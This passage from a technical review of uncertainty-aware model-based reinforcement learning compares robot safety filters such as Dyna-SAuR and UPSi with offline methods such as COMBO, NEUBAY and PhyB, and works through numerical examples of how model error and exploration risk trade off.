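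Counting uncertain transitions as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the filter that ignored uncertainty. The cruder measure in the last row allowed slightly fewer failures, but with it the filter intervened at about half of all steps and left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues call this measure total uncertainty, but it is the variance of the members' means, which is the epistemic part under the law of total variance. A better explanation for the different results may be that the entropy measure gives less weight to a given gap between means where the members predict more noise.

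In another test, a real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It toppled the tower less often with UNISafe than with the filter that ignored uncertainty. Even so, a failure rate of one in five in simulation is far too high for a robot working near people.

#### Dyna-SAuR

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Dyna-SAuR) applies the same principle to measured states. It trains a filter entirely inside an ensemble model, using Infoprop's rollouts. At each state, the filter divides the space of possible actions with a straight boundary. If the policy proposes an action on the wrong side, the robot takes the nearest permitted one.

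The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the system is safe and the model is certain. If either condition fails, the rollout ends with a penalty, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. With these rewards, a value of 50, if accurate, implies an expected time of at least 138 steps before the rollout becomes unsafe or uncertain. A small additional term discourages the filter from forbidding more actions than necessary. As the robot collects data, the certain region grows and the filter can permit more actions.

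Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs on a cart-pole that had to reach a distant goal. On this task and on a simulated two-legged walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with, two of which were designed for safety. Its returns matched or exceeded those of the two safe methods, but Infoprop without a filter had higher returns.

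The method needs about 30,000 steps of experience on the cart-pole and 4 million on the walker before its filter can work. Controllers that were not subject to the safety constraints collected this data, and the comparison counted failures only after every method had received the same amount of initial experience. A laboratory with a fragile robot would have to get its initial data another way.

Safety in the model carries over to reality only if the model is accurate throughout the region classified as certain. In two slices of the cart-pole's state space, every tested state and action in that region had a one-step error below 0.01, and the model was also accurate well beyond it. However, one-step errors of 0.01 that always pointed the same way would add up to 1 after 100 steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues state in an overview of this line of work that Dyna-SAuR does not provide rigorous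 guarantees.

#### UPSi

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a safety filter with a formal guarantee. At every step, UPSi searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. All predicted outcomes must obey the safety constraints and stay where the model is certain, and the sequence must end in a region where the system can remain safe indefinitely.

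Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted sets contain every outcome the real system could reach. The proof relies on Infoprop's assumptions about the model's mean and noise within the certain region. It also requires known limits on how sharply the dynamics and noise can change. In a cart-pole test, all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the sets.

The reinforcement learning version lacks this guarantee. It propagates uncertainty with a simpler Gaussian formula, omits the feedback controller and relaxes the constraints when the search finds no solution. On a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with a twelve-dimensional state, it still broke the constraints less often than an earlier ensemble filter and earned returns about as high as methods without a filter. The improvement was clearest on the cart-pole and the drone. The search is currently too slow for real-time use,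 so the filter has not yet run on a physical robot.

The simplified version could overlook a persistent error. UPSi measures certainty by the share of the predictive variance that comes from noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per step, and the ensemble members disagree about a fixed drift with a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise makes up 96% of the one-step variance, so the model looks certain. But the simplified formula propagates only the noise, which gives a standard deviation of 3.5 after 50 steps. Uncertainty about the drift contributes a standard deviation of 5 over the same steps, so an interval of two standard deviations based on the noise would miss about 25% of outcomes instead of 5%. Replanning at every step limits the harm, since each new plan starts from the agent's actual state.

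#### Uncertainty about the task

None of these three filters yet has a hidden parameter for the task, so none represents task uncertainty separately. If trained on pooled recordings of several tasks, they could make the same confident mistakes as a plain ensemble. Lew and colleagues' framework does represent the payload separately, and its guarantee covers every payload that its learned features can describe, but the newer filters can model more complicated systems.

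### Racing the Mini Wheelbot

In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested uncertainty-aware rollouts on a real Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot with no direct way to steer. It turns through gyroscopic effects and contact with the ground, which are difficult to simulate from physical laws. The researchers used Infoprop to train a racing policy from real experience, without a physics simulator.

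Training began with one minute of data from a person driving the robot with a joystick and a predictive controller. The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real experience and reached its best performance after eleven. Its average speed was then 0.5 metres per second, compared with 0.15 for the joystick-driven controller, and its top speed was 0.97, compared with 0.33. It had learned to take fast corners by slipping in a controlled way.

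This is strong evidence that a learned model can support fast learning on a real machine, but weak evidence about safety. The experiment was a single training run with no safety filter or guarantee. The reward penalised crashes and leaving the track, but Subhasish and colleagues do not report how often either happened. They also did not compare Infoprop with a method that ignores uncertainty, so we can't attribute the fast learning to uncertainty handling alone.

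The model received a short history of estimated states and actions, mainly because the robot's sensors measure its state imperfectly. A history could also let the model infer a hidden parameter, such as the grip of the floor, but the experiment used only one robot on one track and so did not test this.

### Penalise, be conservative or adapt

Researchers disagree about what an agent should do with its remaining uncertainty. The dispute is clearest in offline reinforcement learning.

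MOPO and MOReL take the first position, which is to make uncertain regions unattractive. The best argument for this is that a valid penalty gives a lower bound on the real return. Per-step penalties also suit persistent errors. If the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, a drift of 0.1 per step adds up to 5 over 50 steps, which is the correct spread for a fixed drift. Depeweg and colleagues' results on the industrial benchmark support this position, since penalising epistemic risk reduced both model bias and real cost. However, the lower bound fails if the uncertainty is underestimated, as it often is.

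#### Conservative values without an uncertainty estimate

*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) avoids that weakness by not estimating uncertainty. It trains a value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the return that follows an action, on both recorded and simulated transitions, and adds the following term to the training loss:

$$\kappa\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{model}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

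This lowers the values of states and actions that appear mainly in the model's rollouts and raises the values of recorded ones. The weight $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value is again a lower bound on its real value, but the agent no longer needs an ensemble whose disagreement tracks the error. COMBO performed as well as or better than earlier offline methods on widely used benchmarks, including some with images. Avoiding uncertainty estimates is a reasonable strategy, given how narrow Singh found the intervals of one published ensemble to be.

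The drawback is that COMBO doesn't distinguish reliable extrapolation from unreliable extrapolation, so it would lower the value of a new region even if the model had learned the right dynamics there. Conservatism alone also did badly as a safety filter. When Seo and colleagues adapted COMBO to the block-pulling task, the arm failed in 41% of attempts, the same as with no filter, and its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. COMBO wasn't designed for this problem, so the result counts against using it as a filter more than against the method itself.

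COMBO's term compares simulated states and actions with recorded ones, which creates another difficulty for a family of tasks. If the recordings pool several tasks and the value function has no input for the task, a red agent in blue territory resembles the recorded data, so the term does not make COMBO cautious there.

#### Averaging over models and adapting

Supporters of the third position object that if an agent always avoids uncertainty, it can never learn that an unfamiliar option is good. A Bayes-adaptive agent instead maximises its average return over all plausible models, using a policy that depends on everything it has observed. It can therefore try something, see which models fit the result, and change its behaviour.

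*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty will use that machine forever. In the experiment, the Bayesian agent briefly tried the second machine and then kept whichever seemed better. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine was worse than the first, but much better when the second machine was better.

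Suppose the second machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability, and the agent has 100 plays. If the agent tries the second machine ten times and keeps playing it only if it wins more than five times, it will win about 79 times in total if the machine is good and 47 if it is bad. The average is 63, compared with 50 for the cautious agent.

Ni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY. An ensemble serves as the set of plausible models, and a network with memory learns a policy from rollouts simulated in those models. NEUBAY does not penalize uncertainty, but it stops a rollout when the models' disagreement passes a threshold. Rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, much longer than usual in offline learning.

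The long rollouts reduce the effect of overestimating later rewards. When a rollout stops after $H$ steps, the algorithm adds an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high when nothing penalises unfamiliar actions. Discounting multiplies this estimate by $\gamma^H$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^H$ is 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 300. The return from a long rollout therefore depends mostly on rewards predicted by the model, so the model has to stay accurate throughout. Versions of NEUBAY with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated returns.

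Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour. This pattern fits the argument, because an agent has most to gain from trying new actions when the recorded ones are poor. But the benchmarks measure only returns, so they don't show how often an agent would damage itself while experimenting.

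*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* proposes PhyB, a method that falls between averaging and pessimism. PhyB distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data coverage from uncertainty about which dynamics model is correct. It draws $N$ models from a larger pool, keeps the $k$ that predict the lowest value for the current action, and weights each by $\exp(-q/\lambda)$, where $q$ is the predicted value. If two models predict values of 8 and 10, the weighted value is 8.2 with $\lambda=1$ and 8.9 with $\lambda=10$, compared with a plain average of 9. An engineer can therefore adjust the pessimism continuously by changing $\lambda$. PhyB achieved leading results on several benchmarks.

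However, PhyB chooses and weights the models again at each step. In a family of tasks, this can combine the worst parts of different tasks into one that doesn't exist. Suppose a corridor has an obstacle on the left and then one on the right. A fixed drift would push the agent toward only one of them, but PhyB could use a leftward drift at the first obstacle and a rightward drift at the second. The agent might then reject a route that is risky in each task, but much less risky than the calculation implies.

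Adapting should help most when the uncertainty is about the task, because what the agent learns stays true until the task ends. In the wall example, eight nearly harmless steps removed most of the danger. The benchmarks used to evaluate NEUBAY and PhyB don't test this directly, because each dataset comes from a single environment and the agent has to find out which of its models best describes it.

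Averaging is hard to defend when a test can cause irreversible harm. Suppose trying the bad slot machine also breaks something worth 20 wins. The Bayesian agent will still try the machine, because the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and will refuse only if the damage is worth more than about 26 wins. When an agent treats a patient or controls a robot near people, an engineer may want to forbid such a gamble however large the expected gain. Lew and colleagues' planner avoids it by testing payloads only inside a region known to be safe. But if two tasks behave identically throughout that region, no safe test can distinguish them, and the agent must either stay there or accept some risk.
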